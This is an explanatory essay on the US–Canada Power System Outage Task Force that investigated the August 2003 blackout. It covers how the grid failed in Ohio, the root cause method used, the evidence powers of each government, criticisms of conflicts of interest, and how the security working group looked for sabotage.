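# The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force and Its Security Working Group as a Model for Joint Investigations

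## What failed on 14 August 2003, and what was the Task Force asked to do?

The U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force was a joint body of the American and Canadian governments that investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003, in which much of the northeastern and midwestern United States and most of Ontario lost power. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien set up the Task Force the next day. It had three working groups, on the electric system, nuclear plants and security. The electric group had to work out why the grid had failed, and the security group had to find out whether anyone had caused the failure deliberately. Investigators of other cross-border disasters can face the same two questions, as could those investigating a harmful incident involving an AI system whose developer is in one country and whose victims are in another.

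The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the outage affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load, the demand on the grid at a given moment. The area included parts of eight states as well as Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days (the Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) gives two), and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The Task Force gave no total for Canada, but it reported that gross domestic product fell 0.7% in August, that the country lost a net 18.9 million hours of work, and that Ontario's manufacturers shipped C$2.3 billion less. The blackout may not account for the whole fall in gross domestic product, since that figure covers the entire economy for the full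 month.

### How a shared grid works

The North American grid consists of three networks. The one that failed, the Eastern Interconnection, covers the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and Canada from Saskatchewan to the Maritime Provinces. Its generators all turn in step, at 60 cycles per second, and the international border does not affect where the current flows. Québec mostly escaped the blackout because nearly all its links to its neighbours use direct current, which passes on disturbances less readily.

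Such a network is hard to run for two reasons. Storing large amounts of electricity was too expensive in 2003, so generators had to produce it at the instant customers used it. Operators also mostly cannot choose the route it takes. Alternating current spreads over every path open to it, and more of it flows on paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). If two parallel lines have impedances of Z₁ and Z₂, their flows are in the ratio Z₂ to Z₁. So when one line goes out of service, the power it was carrying moves to the other lines at once, even if they lack the capacity for it.

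The lines that pick up the extra flow heat up, expand and sag. They also use more reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that holds up voltage. The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003), an early chronology, compares voltage to the pressure in a water main. Reactive power does not travel far along a heavily loaded line. If generators near the cities cannot supply enough of it, voltage can drop steeply, and the grid can then no longer bring in power from a distance.

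Operators guard against this with a rule called N-1. They must run the system so that if any single line or generator fails, even the most important, everything else stays within emergency limits. After a failure, they have 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could survive another.

Several kinds of organisation shared the work of running the grid. A utility such as FirstEnergy, in northern Ohio, served customers and ran a "control area", in which its operators balanced generation against load around the clock. North America had about 140 control areas in 2003. Eighteen reliability coordinators oversaw them, monitoring the grid across several utilities' areas. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 control areas. The utility to the south, American Electric Power (AEP), had a different coordinator, PJM. The North American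 Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body founded in 1968 in response to a major blackout in 1965, wrote standards for both countries but could not enforce them; it relied on reciprocity and peer pressure. MISO also had limited authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO full authority.

### The afternoon in Ohio

MISO was the first to lose an accurate picture of the grid. At about 12:15 (all times are Eastern Daylight Time), its state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the regional grid from scattered measurements, began to give bad results because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the program's automatic timer while fixing the problem, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. A second line with a wrong status caused further delay, and the estimator was not fully working again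 until 16:04.

At 13:31 a 597-megawatt generating unit at Eastlake, on the shore of Lake Erie, shut down. Cleveland and Akron then had to draw more power from farther away. When investigators ran their simulations with the unit still operating, the emergency-level overloads that threatened the area after 15:05 did not occur. The Task Force stressed, however, that the shutdown did not start the blackout.

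Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. It was part of the energy management system, which operators use to monitor and control their part of the grid. Most of that system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to MISO and AEP, but alarms no longer sounded or printed, and FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to warn of the failure. The company's computer staff knew that servers were down and worked on them without telling the control room. For more than an hour, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

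During that hour, three high-voltage (345-kilovolt) lines into the Cleveland–Akron area failed within 36 minutes after touching trees: Harding–Chamberlin at 15:05:41, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32:03 and Star–South Canton at 15:41:35. The investigators blamed the height of the trees, not overloading as is often said, although extra heat did make the later lines sag somewhat. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, Hanna–Juniper 88%, and Star–South Canton 93% of its emergency rating. At those loads, all three lines should have hung clear of the trees.

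There is good evidence that the lines touched trees. Relay recordings from Harding–Chamberlin show the usual pattern of a short circuit through a tree, and a field team found the remains of a tree with burn marks at the spot. A tree-trimming crew working near Hanna–Juniper saw the contact happen. To rule out older damage, the team also checked the lines' outage history and found no sustained outage known to have been caused by a tree from the start of 2001 until 14 August 2003.

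Each failure shifted more load onto the remaining lines. When Hanna–Juniper failed, the more than 1,200 megavolt-amperes it had carried (real and reactive power combined) shifted to other lines into Cleveland, and the load on Star–South Canton rose from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%. FirstEnergy had been in breach of N-1 since the first failure. It had 30 minutes to correct this, but the second line failed after 26, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know that they had lost a line.

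People outside FirstEnergy kept telling its operators that something was wrong. AEP called at 14:32 about a brief trip on Star–South Canton, a line the two companies shared, and called again at 15:19, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm and so saw no problem. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and called back twice, more worried each time. FirstEnergy's control room operators began to realize that the trouble was on their own system only at around 15:45. By then the lower-voltage 138-kilovolt lines were failing too, sixteen of them in the end, and Akron was losing power.

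FirstEnergy's only remaining way to prevent the blackout was to deliberately cut off about 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody at the company tried it. The Task Force's final report is not entirely consistent about how long this would have worked. In one passage, the investigators concluded that a cut of this size could have averted the blackout at any time before the next major line failed at 16:05:57. In another, they acknowledged that it may already have been too late by 15:46.

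### Seven minutes of cascade

The Sammis–Star line, the last 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the east of the state, failed at 16:05:57 without touching a tree. Protective relays disconnect lines when they detect a fault. The most common kind divides voltage by current to get an apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so Z is low. On Sammis–Star, the load was above 120% of the line's rating and the voltage was depressed, which also made Z low. The relay, working as designed, therefore treated the overload as a distant short circuit and disconnected a line that had no fault.

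For three minutes the grid settled after each new loss. Then two more large lines in Ohio went out of service, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, and after 16:10:36 relays across western Ohio and Michigan began disconnecting lines in quick succession. At 16:10:38 Cleveland lost its path from Pennsylvania, and the power that had been flowing that way shifted to the only route left, counterclockwise around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario into Michigan. The flow from Ontario into Michigan reached 3,700 megawatts, and little more than a second later 2,100 megawatts were moving in the opposite direction, a change too fast for any operator to act on.

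By 16:10:45 relays had cut the Northeast and most of Ontario off from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. This region had been importing power and now had too little generation of its own. It broke into smaller islands. Generation and demand balanced in some of them, including most of New England and about half of western New York, while others went dark. Ontario lost 22,500 of its roughly 24,000 megawatts of demand. The cascade was over by about 16:12, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

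The investigators had the firmest evidence for the Ohio phase, which is the part that matters for determining who or what started the blackout. Telephone recordings, relay data, physical remains and simulations of that phase all agreed. When the investigators finished the final report, their simulation of the cascade had reached only 16:10:40, and for the seconds after that they offered what they called their best hypotheses.

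### The causes found

The Task Force put the causes into four groups. FirstEnergy and the regional reliability council that should have checked its work did not understand how close the Cleveland–Akron area was to voltage instability. FirstEnergy's staff did not recognise that their system was deteriorating. The company let trees grow too tall under its lines. The reliability coordinators, MISO and PJM, failed to give effective help during the events. The first group is not in the interim report because the analysis behind it came later.

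All four causes are failures by organisations, because the Task Force used the word "cause" for failings by the bodies responsible for foreseeing trouble and preparing for it. Under this definition, insufficient reactive power was an issue in the blackout, but the cause was poor management of reactive power. This approach is typical of a safety investigation, which examines why something failed in order to prevent a repeat, not to establish criminal guilt. FirstEnergy still received most of the blame, although it was not far out of line with its industry. A consultant's study for the investigation judged that the company's tree-cutting was within common practice but that the common practice was inadequate, and NERC had no standard on the subject.

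### The mandate and the calendar

The Task Force's founding document is a single paragraph, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2003), dated 15 August. In it, the two countries agreed to identify the causes of the outage and look for ways to prevent others. They named Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, and Herb Dhaliwal, Canada's minister of natural resources, as co-chairs. The statement does not mention sabotage or security. The Task Force then split its work into two phases. Phase I was to determine what caused the outage and why nobody contained it, and Phase II was to recommend ways to make future outages rarer and smaller.

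| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 August 2003 | The blackout |
| 1 | 15 August 2003 | Bush and Chrétien create the Task Force |
| 6 | 20 August 2003 | The co-chairs, meeting in Detroit, agree an outline of the work |
| 13 | 27 August 2003 | The co-chairs announce the three working groups |
| 29 | 12 September 2003 | The Task Force issues a timeline of events |
| 97 | 19 November 2003 | Interim report, which completes Phase I |
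| 235 | 5 April 2004 | Final report, which completes Phase II |

The timeline released on day 29 was deliberately limited. It covered events on the larger lines and at the big power plants, with an explicit warning that it neither explained the blackout nor assigned fault. The final report still changed parts of it. The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force put the loss of Sammis–Star at 16:06:03, six seconds later than the final figure, and could give no reason for the failure of Harding–Chamberlin. It attributed the failure of another line, in southwestern Ohio, to a brush fire, whereas the final report attributes it to a tree. Unreliable timestamps were part of the difficulty. Some of the computers that stamped the records had fallen behind under the volume of data, and others ran on clocks that nobody had set to the national time standard, so the investigators had to identify events whose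 times they could trust and work outwards from those.

The blackout raised fears of an attack because the hijackings of 11 September 2001 were less than two years past and nobody could yet explain why New York City had lost power. The White House discounted terrorism before it knew the cause. About four hours after the cascade, Bush (2003) said in *Remarks on the Power Blackout in Portions of North America* that the one thing he thought he could say for certain was that this was not a terrorist act. In the same remarks, he mentioned reports of a lightning strike at Niagara Falls and promised to find out the cause. On 18 August, a reporter raised a claim of responsibility by al-Qaeda. The president's spokesman replied that there was still no indication of terrorism, and moments later said that the cause was still unknown (White House, *Press Gaggle by Scott McClellan*, 2003).

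Two days after that exchange, the question became part of the investigation. According to ACHR News' *U.S. Canadian Task Force Studies Blackout* (2003), the outline of 20 August assigned the electric group to reconstruct the events and identify why the system failed, and the security group to prepare a complete account of any security events that might have contributed.

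## How was the work divided, and what evidence could the investigators demand?

The Task Force's eight members, four from each country, all headed government departments or regulators. Besides Abraham, the American members were Secretary of Homeland Security Tom Ridge, Pat Wood of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the wholesale power market, and Nils Diaz of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Besides Dhaliwal, the Canadian members were Deputy Prime Minister John Manley, Kenneth Vollman of the National Energy Board, and Linda Keen of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. Half the Canadian side changed between the interim and final reports, after Paul Martin succeeded Chrétien as prime minister in December 2003. John Efford replaced Dhaliwal, and Anne McLellan replaced Manley.

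The eight Task Force members left the investigation to three working groups. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the groups' co-chairs drew up assignments, teams of specialists carried them out, and the groups combined the results. The Task Force and the co-chairs then decided when a report was ready for the public. Abraham (2003) said in *Remarks by Secretary of Energy Spencer Abraham* that the Task Force had voted unanimously on 18 November to accept the groups' findings so far.

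| Group | Co-chairs | US members | Canadian members | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | David Meyer (US energy department), Alison Silverstein (FERC), Thomas Rusnov (Natural Resources Canada) | 13 | 4 | State utility regulators, federal officials, power company executives |
| Nuclear | Nils Diaz (Nuclear Regulatory Commission), Linda Keen (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission) | 12 | 5 | Nuclear regulators, state officials, the head of an Ontario nuclear operator |
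| Security | Robert Liscouski (US homeland security department), William Elliott (Canada's Privy Council Office) | 15 | 8 | Police, intelligence officers, state and provincial security officials |

The counts include the co-chairs. Americans outnumbered Canadians mainly because each of the eight affected states had a seat in every group. Indiana, where MISO had its headquarters, also had a seat in the electric group.

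### One team for the grid, two for the reactors

The electric group's investigators worked with NERC as a single binational team. They divided the work by subject rather than nationality, with some people investigating trees and others relays or control-room software. They came from US federal agencies and national laboratories, Canada's National Energy Board, the power companies of both countries and NERC's staff. According to *Data Management Issues Associated with the August 14, 2003 Blackout Investigation*, a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, NERC supported the electric group in particular.

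The nuclear group had leaders from both countries but published separate American and Canadian findings. Reactor designs in the two countries differ a good deal, and both regulators had asked for sections they could also use as regulatory documents. Each side sent questions to its own plants and compared the answers with the plants' designs.

Both sides' main conclusion was that the nuclear plants did not set off the blackout or spread it beyond the normal effect of shutting down when the grid becomes unstable. In the United States, nine reactors shut down automatically within about 60 seconds, and operators kept them safe until they restarted between 17 and 22 August. Another 70 experienced the disturbance but kept running.

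Of the eleven Ontario reactors that had been running at high power, seven shut down. The other four disconnected from the grid but kept running at 60% power, as some Canadian designs can, and were back on the grid within six hours. The Canadian investigators found that operating rules on one type of control rod may have stopped some reactors from returning to service within an hour, and that equipment problems at the Pickering B plant had temporarily weakened some of its safety barriers. The nuclear commission could not open its emergency centre at first because its head office had lost power.

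### Tracing a failure backwards

The electric group used root cause analysis to find out why the grid had failed. Investigators have also applied this method to airplane crashes, nuclear incidents and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. They work backwards from the event, proposing a cause at each step and asking whether the event could have happened without it. If so, they try another cause. Otherwise, they keep it and look for what caused it.

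One step in testing a proposed cause is to ask whether the failure would have happened without it. For Harding–Chamberlin, the first of the three 345-kilovolt lines to fail, a possible explanation is that heavy load made the line sag. The evidence rules this out, because the line was carrying only 44% of its rating and would not have sagged much at that load, even in still air.

The next proposed cause is a tree. The investigators used relay data to locate the short circuit, and there they found a felled tree 42 feet long under a wire 46 feet 7 inches above the ground. The tree had been at least 42 feet tall, since someone had already removed parts of it, and current can arc across a gap. Burn marks began at 35 feet 8 inches. The tree passes the test because without it there would have been no short circuit at that spot, and the line, at 44% load, would have stayed in service.

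The next question is why a tree that tall was there. FirstEnergy cut trees along its lines on a five-year cycle and flew over each line twice a year. Observers on the spring 2003 flights had noted fewer problems than in the previous two years, which the Task Force took as a sign that people in aircraft cannot judge the gap between a tree and a wire very well. FirstEnergy's agreements with landowners gave it the right to cut such trees down. Under the method's rules, if a party could have prevented a key event and had a duty to do so, its failure to act is a root cause, and the investigators can stop there. They can also stop at a condition that nobody can correct because of the laws of physics, existing law or "fundamental policy". This second stopping rule is relevant to the complaints about the investigation.

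The "would it have tripped anyway?" test has a known weakness when causes are redundant. If two trees had stood under the same stretch of wire, each tall enough to cause a short circuit, removing only one would not have prevented the trip, and a careless investigator would have cleared both. The method therefore lets investigators remove a combination of causes together. Even then, the test cannot distinguish neglect from intent, since a tree left to grow and a tree felled onto a line would both count as causes. That is one reason why a different group handled the question of intent.

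### Rebuilding the afternoon

For most steps in the outage, the investigators had no physical object, such as a tree, to measure. They needed the order of events and a way to simulate the afternoon with one thing changed.

Investigators worked out the order of events from a list of more than 800 occasions when a line, transformer or generator switched off or on, most of them between 16:06 and 16:12. Unsynchronised clocks made the list hard to compile. At the Perry, Fermi 2, Oyster Creek and Nine Mile 1 nuclear plants, for example, the generator tripped first and the reactor followed immediately, but the recorded times do not show this. Owners of other power plants reported when a unit had tripped without making clear whether they meant the moment its protection detected a problem or the moment, several seconds later, when it stopped delivering power. The cascade cut off the Northeast within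 seconds, so such a difference is enough to make an effect look like a cause.

For the reruns, a team of about 40 people built a computer model of the grid as it stood from 15:00 onwards. FirstEnergy supplied both the starting model and the measurements used to check it for the Cleveland–Akron area, where the modelled flows closely matched the real ones on each line. Relying on the company under suspicion for both might well worry an investigator, but FirstEnergy would have risked being caught if it had supplied false figures, because AEP, MISO and PJM had received much of the same information live that afternoon.

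The team's most useful result was that the grid at 15:05, just before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, would have withstood any one of the more than 800 single failures the team simulated, including the loss of that line. The Task Force concluded that no electrical condition before 15:05 had directly caused the blackout. This ruled out several popular explanations, including the generators that were out of service that day, heavy power flows across the region and low voltages in the morning. The team also used the model to test separate incidents. For example, it found no electrical connection between the trouble in Ohio and the failures of several Indiana lines that began at about noon.

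This type of model assumes a grid in a steady state, so it was adequate only for events up to about 16:05. In the second phase, other investigators took over, using simulations of how the grid changed over time. A separate planning team ran more than 10,000 simulations of the Cleveland–Akron area under different loads and failures. Its work led to the finding on voltage instability, which does not appear in the interim report.

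### What each government could compel

The two governments had very different powers to get evidence. Abraham opened the American investigation under section 11 of the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act and section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act, both from 1974. These sections let the energy department collect any energy information the secretary considered necessary for making energy policy. Its staff could inspect energy facilities and business premises, copy records and question people.

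In Canada, the Task Force was legally a "non-statutory, advisory body" with no legal personality. It could not compel anyone there to testify or hand over documents, search premises or seize anything, so it relied on voluntary disclosure. In the United States, the compulsory powers belonged to the energy department, so the Task Force itself had none in either country.

This asymmetry probably did little harm, partly because the blackout happened to begin in Ohio and the organisations the investigation criticised most, FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM, were all American. Ontario's companies were mostly affected by failures that began elsewhere, so they had good reason to help. Hydro One, which owned most of Ontario's transmission lines, had recorders that captured power flows, voltages and frequency during the cascade, and the investigators organised much of their analysis of the cascade around these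 and similar recordings. If the first lines had failed near Toronto, the Task Force would have had to ask the company at fault to volunteer evidence against itself.

Compulsory powers did not ensure good answers either. The team studying generators sent their owners an extensive data request in the first phase, but most of the replies did not arrive until the second. Many owners said little about why their units had shut down or the conditions at the time. The Task Force does not say which country these owners were in, so the delays cannot simply be attributed to Canada's voluntary system. It conceded that nobody may ever fully establish what happened to all the generators. That gap affects the account of how the blackout spread much more than that of how it began.

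### One store of evidence and one public voice

Interviewers connected with the US energy department were questioning control-room staff on 19 August, eight days before the co-chairs announced the working groups. On 22 and 26 August NERC told the reliability coordinators to gather logs, alarm records, fault recordings and operators' transcripts from the control areas under them. In September it asked FirstEnergy for its voltage and reactive power studies going back to 1990. The investigators held three technical meetings with the companies before the interim report to fill gaps in the data and agree on what the data meant.

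Everything went into one electronic "data warehouse" at NERC's headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey, which grew to more than 10,000 files and over 20 gigabytes. A company that had given material to either the energy department or NERC did not have to give it to the other. This saved work and let all the teams use the same validated data. It also reduced the effect of the legal asymmetry, because evidence that an American official could have demanded was stored with evidence that a Canadian company had volunteered. The drawback was that NERC, whose own rules the investigators were examining, had custody of the evidence.

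Physical evidence was harder to secure. When the field team visited Hanna–Juniper in October, little remained of the tree except a 14-inch-wide stump, and the investigators relied on photographs and a witness. At Star–South Canton, they could not find all the pieces of the tree or confirm where its stump had been. Charred limbs and disturbed soil nearby still pointed to a short circuit, but earlier visits would have produced a better record. The Task Force later recommended that agencies be ready to order the preservation of records in future inquiries.

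Everyone in the working groups and investigating teams signed an agreement to keep the data confidential. They also promised not to make "independent or premature statements" about the investigation to the press or public, a rule that stayed in force in the second phase. Companies will hand over telephone recordings and details of their weak points more readily if they expect them to stay confidential. The ban on independent statements also prevented the two governments from blaming each other's grids while investigators were still gathering facts.

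The same rule makes agreement among the investigators harder to interpret. If an engineer on the team had thought a finding was wrong, the public would not have heard about it at the time, so the unanimous vote that Abraham announced is only modest evidence that everyone was convinced. Other inquiries provided a partial outside check. The utility commissions of New York, Ohio and Michigan, New York's grid operator, and ECAR, FirstEnergy's regional reliability council, all produced their own studies, which the Task Force's investigators used.

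### Were the investigators judging themselves?

People objected to the arrangement before it had produced anything. In *Independent Task Force Should Investigate Blackout; Public Should Not Trust DOE-Led Team*, Hauter (2003) argued for the consumer group Public Citizen that the Bush administration was too close to the energy industry to lead the inquiry. She accused the energy department of already protecting the utilities. Her objection could only be a prediction, because she made it on 20 August, six days after the blackout.

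The membership lists give the objection some support. FERC had approved the division of responsibilities between MISO and PJM, and its chairman sat on the Task Force while his adviser co-chaired the electric group. Managers from ECAR and two other regional councils guided the simulation work. MISO and PJM supplied people to the team that simulated the cascade. The NERC team that looked for violations of NERC's rules consisted of people who had worked in NERC's compliance programme.

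In the nuclear group, the Canadians' job included assessing the regulator's performance, and the regulator's president was the co-chair. Duncan Hawthorne, chief executive of Bruce Power, was also a Canadian member, and the Canadian findings commend his staff for their response. The praise may be deserved, since three of the four reactors that stayed ready to restart were at the company's Bruce B plant, but it would be more credible if Hawthorne had not been in the group that gave it.

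The investigators nevertheless criticised several of the organisations involved. They listed seven violations of NERC's standards, four by FirstEnergy, two by MISO and one by MISO and PJM together. The final report dropped two violations from the interim report and added three. Although ECAR helped guide the simulations, the investigators found that it had failed to review FirstEnergy's voltage criteria.

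Executives from Hydro One and the New York Power Authority sat in the electric group, but nobody from FirstEnergy did, so any bias from conflicts of interest may have been towards finding the fault in Ohio. The best protection against that bias was the evidence used for the Ohio phase, such as relay recordings and charred trees, which look the same to engineers from any company. Without industry engineers, the investigators would have struggled to read thousands of relay records.

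The Task Force reported that some of NERC's standards were vague, that it had been slow to fix known weaknesses, that its audits were not thorough enough and that it was not structurally independent of the industry. NERC's budget of $13 million a year came from companies' dues, paid through the regional councils. But the Task Force attributed many of these problems to NERC's lack of authority rather than to ineffectiveness, and it called for a law giving reliability standards legal force. NERC had already been asking for such a law, so its willingness to accept the criticism is weak evidence of how it would have responded to findings that did not support its request.

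### The complaint about deregulation

Critics outside the industry objected more to what the investigators had left out than to what they had found in Ohio. On the day the interim report appeared, Claybrook (2003), in *Government Blackout Report Misses the Root Cause*, blamed deregulation for the blackout. She argued that it had filled the grid with power plants whose owners had no duty to put reliability before profit, and had undermined the old cooperation among local monopolies. Hauter (2004), in *Report Fails to Identify Real Cause of 2003 Blackout*, made the same criticism of the final report. Hill, in *Statement of IBEW President Edwin D. Hill*, also blamed deregulation on behalf of the electrical workers' union, and accused the Task Force of intentionally leaving it out.

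The omission was less complete than Hill suggested. The final report discusses the restructuring of the industry and acknowledges that it had changed the incentives on which voluntary standards depended. The Task Force also heard the argument at public meetings in Cleveland, New York and Toronto in December 2003 and in written comments. Some of the more than 100 commenters it listed were insiders, including four people from NERC, one of the electric group's members and one of its co-chairs. Those who raised a possible link between competition and the blackout included Canada's public employees' union and FirstEnergy itself.

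The investigators had evidence against the narrower versions of this argument. They found that the long-distance power sales recorded for the hour from 15:00 had very little effect on the overloaded lines in Ohio. The Star–South Canton line was mostly carrying power for customers in the area. They also used the result for 15:05 to rule out a shortage of reactive power from independent power plants as a direct cause.

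Critics made the broader argument that competition had given companies reasons to neglect maintenance and planning. The Task Force replied that if the companies had followed the existing rules, the disturbance would not have occurred or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area. That may well be true, but it leaves open why the companies had not followed the rules, which is what a root cause analysis is supposed to determine. The Task Force instead recommended an independent study of competition and reliability.

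The rule about when to stop allows investigators to treat existing law and fundamental policy as conditions that nobody can correct. The Task Force did not say that it had set restructuring aside for this reason, and it did not treat all law as fixed, since it wanted Congress to make reliability standards mandatory. It therefore had to judge which policies to question, and the people making that judgement included officials responsible for the policies.

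The Task Force named no government department or regulator in its four groups of causes. Yet FERC had approved the arrangement between MISO and PJM after only a provisional assurance from NERC that it would be reliable. The Task Force found that MISO did not yet have all the capabilities its job required. It noted in FERC's defence that the commission had limited authority to strengthen MISO, and it recommended that FERC not approve new operators until they could do their jobs. A panel without FERC's chairman might have been blunter about FERC's role.

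## How did the security group look for an attacker?

Root cause analysis could not establish whether a failure was deliberate or the result of neglect, so the security group took up the question of intent. It looked for a "malicious cyber event", which it defined as the manipulation of data, software or hardware to deliberately disrupt the systems that control and support the generation and delivery of electric power. Breaking into FirstEnergy's alarm software to keep its operators from noticing problems would fit this definition, but blowing up a pylon would not. Strictly speaking, neither would a computer worm that reached the software by chance, because its author had not aimed at the grid, though the group considered worms anyway.

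The grid's physical equipment was outside the group's scope. The group had offered to investigate physical security breaches unrelated to computers, but none came to its attention.

Officials described the job more broadly than this. Abraham said in November that it was to find out whether any intentional actions were among the causes. The energy department's Denise Swink wrote in September that the group was examining whether a physical or computer security breach had contributed, according to the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Power Blackouts for the Nation's Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2005), a hearing record. Robert Liscouski, the group's American co-chair, wrote in a statement for the same hearing that it was trying to determine whether a cyber event had caused or significantly contributed to the blackout. Liscouski's version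 is the accurate one. Abraham's description could have led people to think that police officers had inspected the power lines for sabotage, but that evidence came from the engineers.

### Whom the group asked

The group also limited itself to American companies that the electric group had placed early in the chain of events. It interviewed people from FirstEnergy, AEP, MISO, PJM, the regional council ECAR, the midwestern utility Cinergy, and General Electric's power systems division, which had supplied FirstEnergy's control-room software. The inquiry covered Canadian power companies only through a survey, posted on their trade association's members-only website, that asked whether they used the alarm software that had failed at FirstEnergy. The replies indicated that none did.

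This was a sensible way to look for whoever started the blackout, because a hacker who reached a control room in Toronto at 16:11 could not have caused line failures in Ohio an hour earlier. It was less complete as a search for someone who had made the blackout worse, which the mandate also covered. The group acknowledged that its findings applied only to the organisations it had surveyed.

The security group's work began on 22 and 23 August, several days before the co-chairs announced the working groups, when computer security specialists met power engineers in Baltimore to learn what an investigation would require. On 8 September, at a meeting in Newark, New Jersey, the companies involved in the outage answered questions about what they had experienced before, during and after it. Members of the group took part in interviews with FirstEnergy's grid operators on 8 and 9 October and with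 Cinergy's on 10 October, eight weeks after the outage. The group also had telephone transcripts, police and intelligence information, and the electric group's working papers.

Swink's September statement had mentioned forensic work on data as well as interviews, but the group decided that it did not need to examine the companies' log data and relied mainly on interviews and documents. Interviews are good at bringing out things that staff noticed but did not think important, but much worse at revealing an intruder whom nobody noticed. *Hackers Did Not Cause Blackout* (Krebs, 2003) reported that the consultant Joseph Weiss thought the vast majority of American power plants and substations had no technology for detecting electronic intrusions. Employees at such a site could honestly have told an investigator that they had seen no sign of a hacker even if there had been one.

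### Six sub-teams

The group divided its work among six sub-teams that included specialists from government, industry and universities. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force, helped lead three of them even though all the companies examined were American.

| Sub-team | Leaders | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber analysis | CERT Coordination Center (a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University), RCMP | Whether anyone had used computer networks to cause the outage |
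| Intelligence analysis | US homeland security department, RCMP | Threats, claims of responsibility and police reports |
| Physical analysis | US Secret Service, RCMP | Break-ins at control rooms and computer centres |
| Policies and procedures | US homeland security department, Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada | How companies maintained and restored their control systems |
| Supporting infrastructure | US homeland security department, Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada | Cooling, backup power and telecommunications |
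| Root cause liaison | Not named in the final report | Whether malice lay behind the causes that the electric group found |

The cyber analysts read NERC's standards to gauge the industry's general level of security, and they asked software vendors about known flaws. They also reviewed a study done for the Department of Homeland Security on whether the Blaster worm, which was spreading across the internet at the time, had affected the grid.

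The physical analysts wanted to know whether an outsider or an employee had gained physical access to the computers, since someone with a key to the server room doesn't need to break through a firewall. They drew up questions about where the server rooms were, who could enter them, what cameras, alarms, locks, fire protection and water systems they had, and how staff reported unusual incidents. Site visits let them check some of this for themselves, but the final report bases their finding of no break-in on interviews. It also says that they considered an attack by an insider, but doesn't explain how they tested for one. This is a gap, because an employee who misused legitimate access would have left the locks and alarms undisturbed.

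The policies sub-team asked how the companies upgraded and patched their control systems, and what they would do if a system failed or they discovered a hacker in it. The group's interviews showed that some companies ran unnecessary software services, controlled access loosely, were poor at installing patches, or had inadequate security documentation. These weaknesses would have given an attacker openings, so the group could not support its conclusion by arguing that the systems were too well defended for an attack to have succeeded. This does not suggest that anyone used those openings.

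The infrastructure sub-team asked each organisation whether it had lost any supporting service, such as water cooling or air conditioning, around the time of the outage, and whether anyone had been doing maintenance, installation, testing or exercises. It asked because control-room computers can stop when a room overheats, a power supply fails or a contractor disconnects the wrong cable, and an attacker can cause any of these without touching the software. The sub-team also asked the vendors some of the same questions.

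### Joining the two inquiries

The root cause liaison sub-team followed the electric group's analysis. As the group's engineers identified each potential root cause, the sub-team worked with them to assess whether it had any link to physical or computer sabotage.

This step depends on what counts as a cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) states that the investigators had verified that each cause was present before the blackout and necessary for it. If the engineers have a complete list of these conditions, which together were enough to bring down the grid, then an attacker who caused the blackout must have brought about at least one of them. The security investigators can therefore ask who or what produced each condition, instead of searching every computer in the Northeast.

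This saved a lot of work, but it also made the security group's answer depend on the electric group's list. If the engineers had overlooked a condition, the liaison sub-team would have had no reason to ask about it, and the security group would probably not have interviewed the company where it arose.

The electric group traced each chain of causes to a duty that someone had neglected, such as the failure of FirstEnergy's staff to recognise that their system was deteriorating. That finding is enough for engineers who want to prevent another blackout, but it would be equally true if a hacker had switched off the alarms. To detect an attack, investigators also have to ask why the alarms stopped. The liaison sub-team therefore had to examine the intermediate steps as well as the root causes. The final report does not show whether it did so every time, because it gives the sub-team's conclusion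 that there was no causal link between the outage and malicious activity, but not the individual checks.

### An engineer's lunch

The group published a timeline of computer events, compiled from discussions with FirstEnergy and MISO, that is detailed enough to apply the liaison question to a real case. At about 12:40 an engineer at MISO switched off the trigger that ran the state estimator every five minutes, and at about 13:30 the engineer went to lunch without switching it back on. MISO's estimate of the grid's condition stopped updating, which an insider working for an attacker would have wanted.

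The lapse delayed MISO's discovery that the Stuart–Atlanta line in southwestern Ohio had failed at 14:02. With the trigger on, the estimator would have shown a mismatch within about five minutes. Because it was off, nobody noticed a problem until 14:40, when a colleague saw that the program was not producing solutions. An engineer switched the trigger back on at 14:44, but MISO did not identify the line's status as the problem until about 15:29. If MISO had started the same 45 minutes of work at 14:07, it could have had a working model by 14:52, before FirstEnergy lost its first major line at 15:05.

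Switching off the estimator's trigger was probably not sabotage. The estimator's results did not match the measurements because its model showed a Cinergy line in service that had been out since 12:12, and correcting such a mismatch requires switching off the trigger. By 13:00 the engineer had corrected the model and obtained two valid solutions, which someone trying to disable MISO's monitoring would be unlikely to do.

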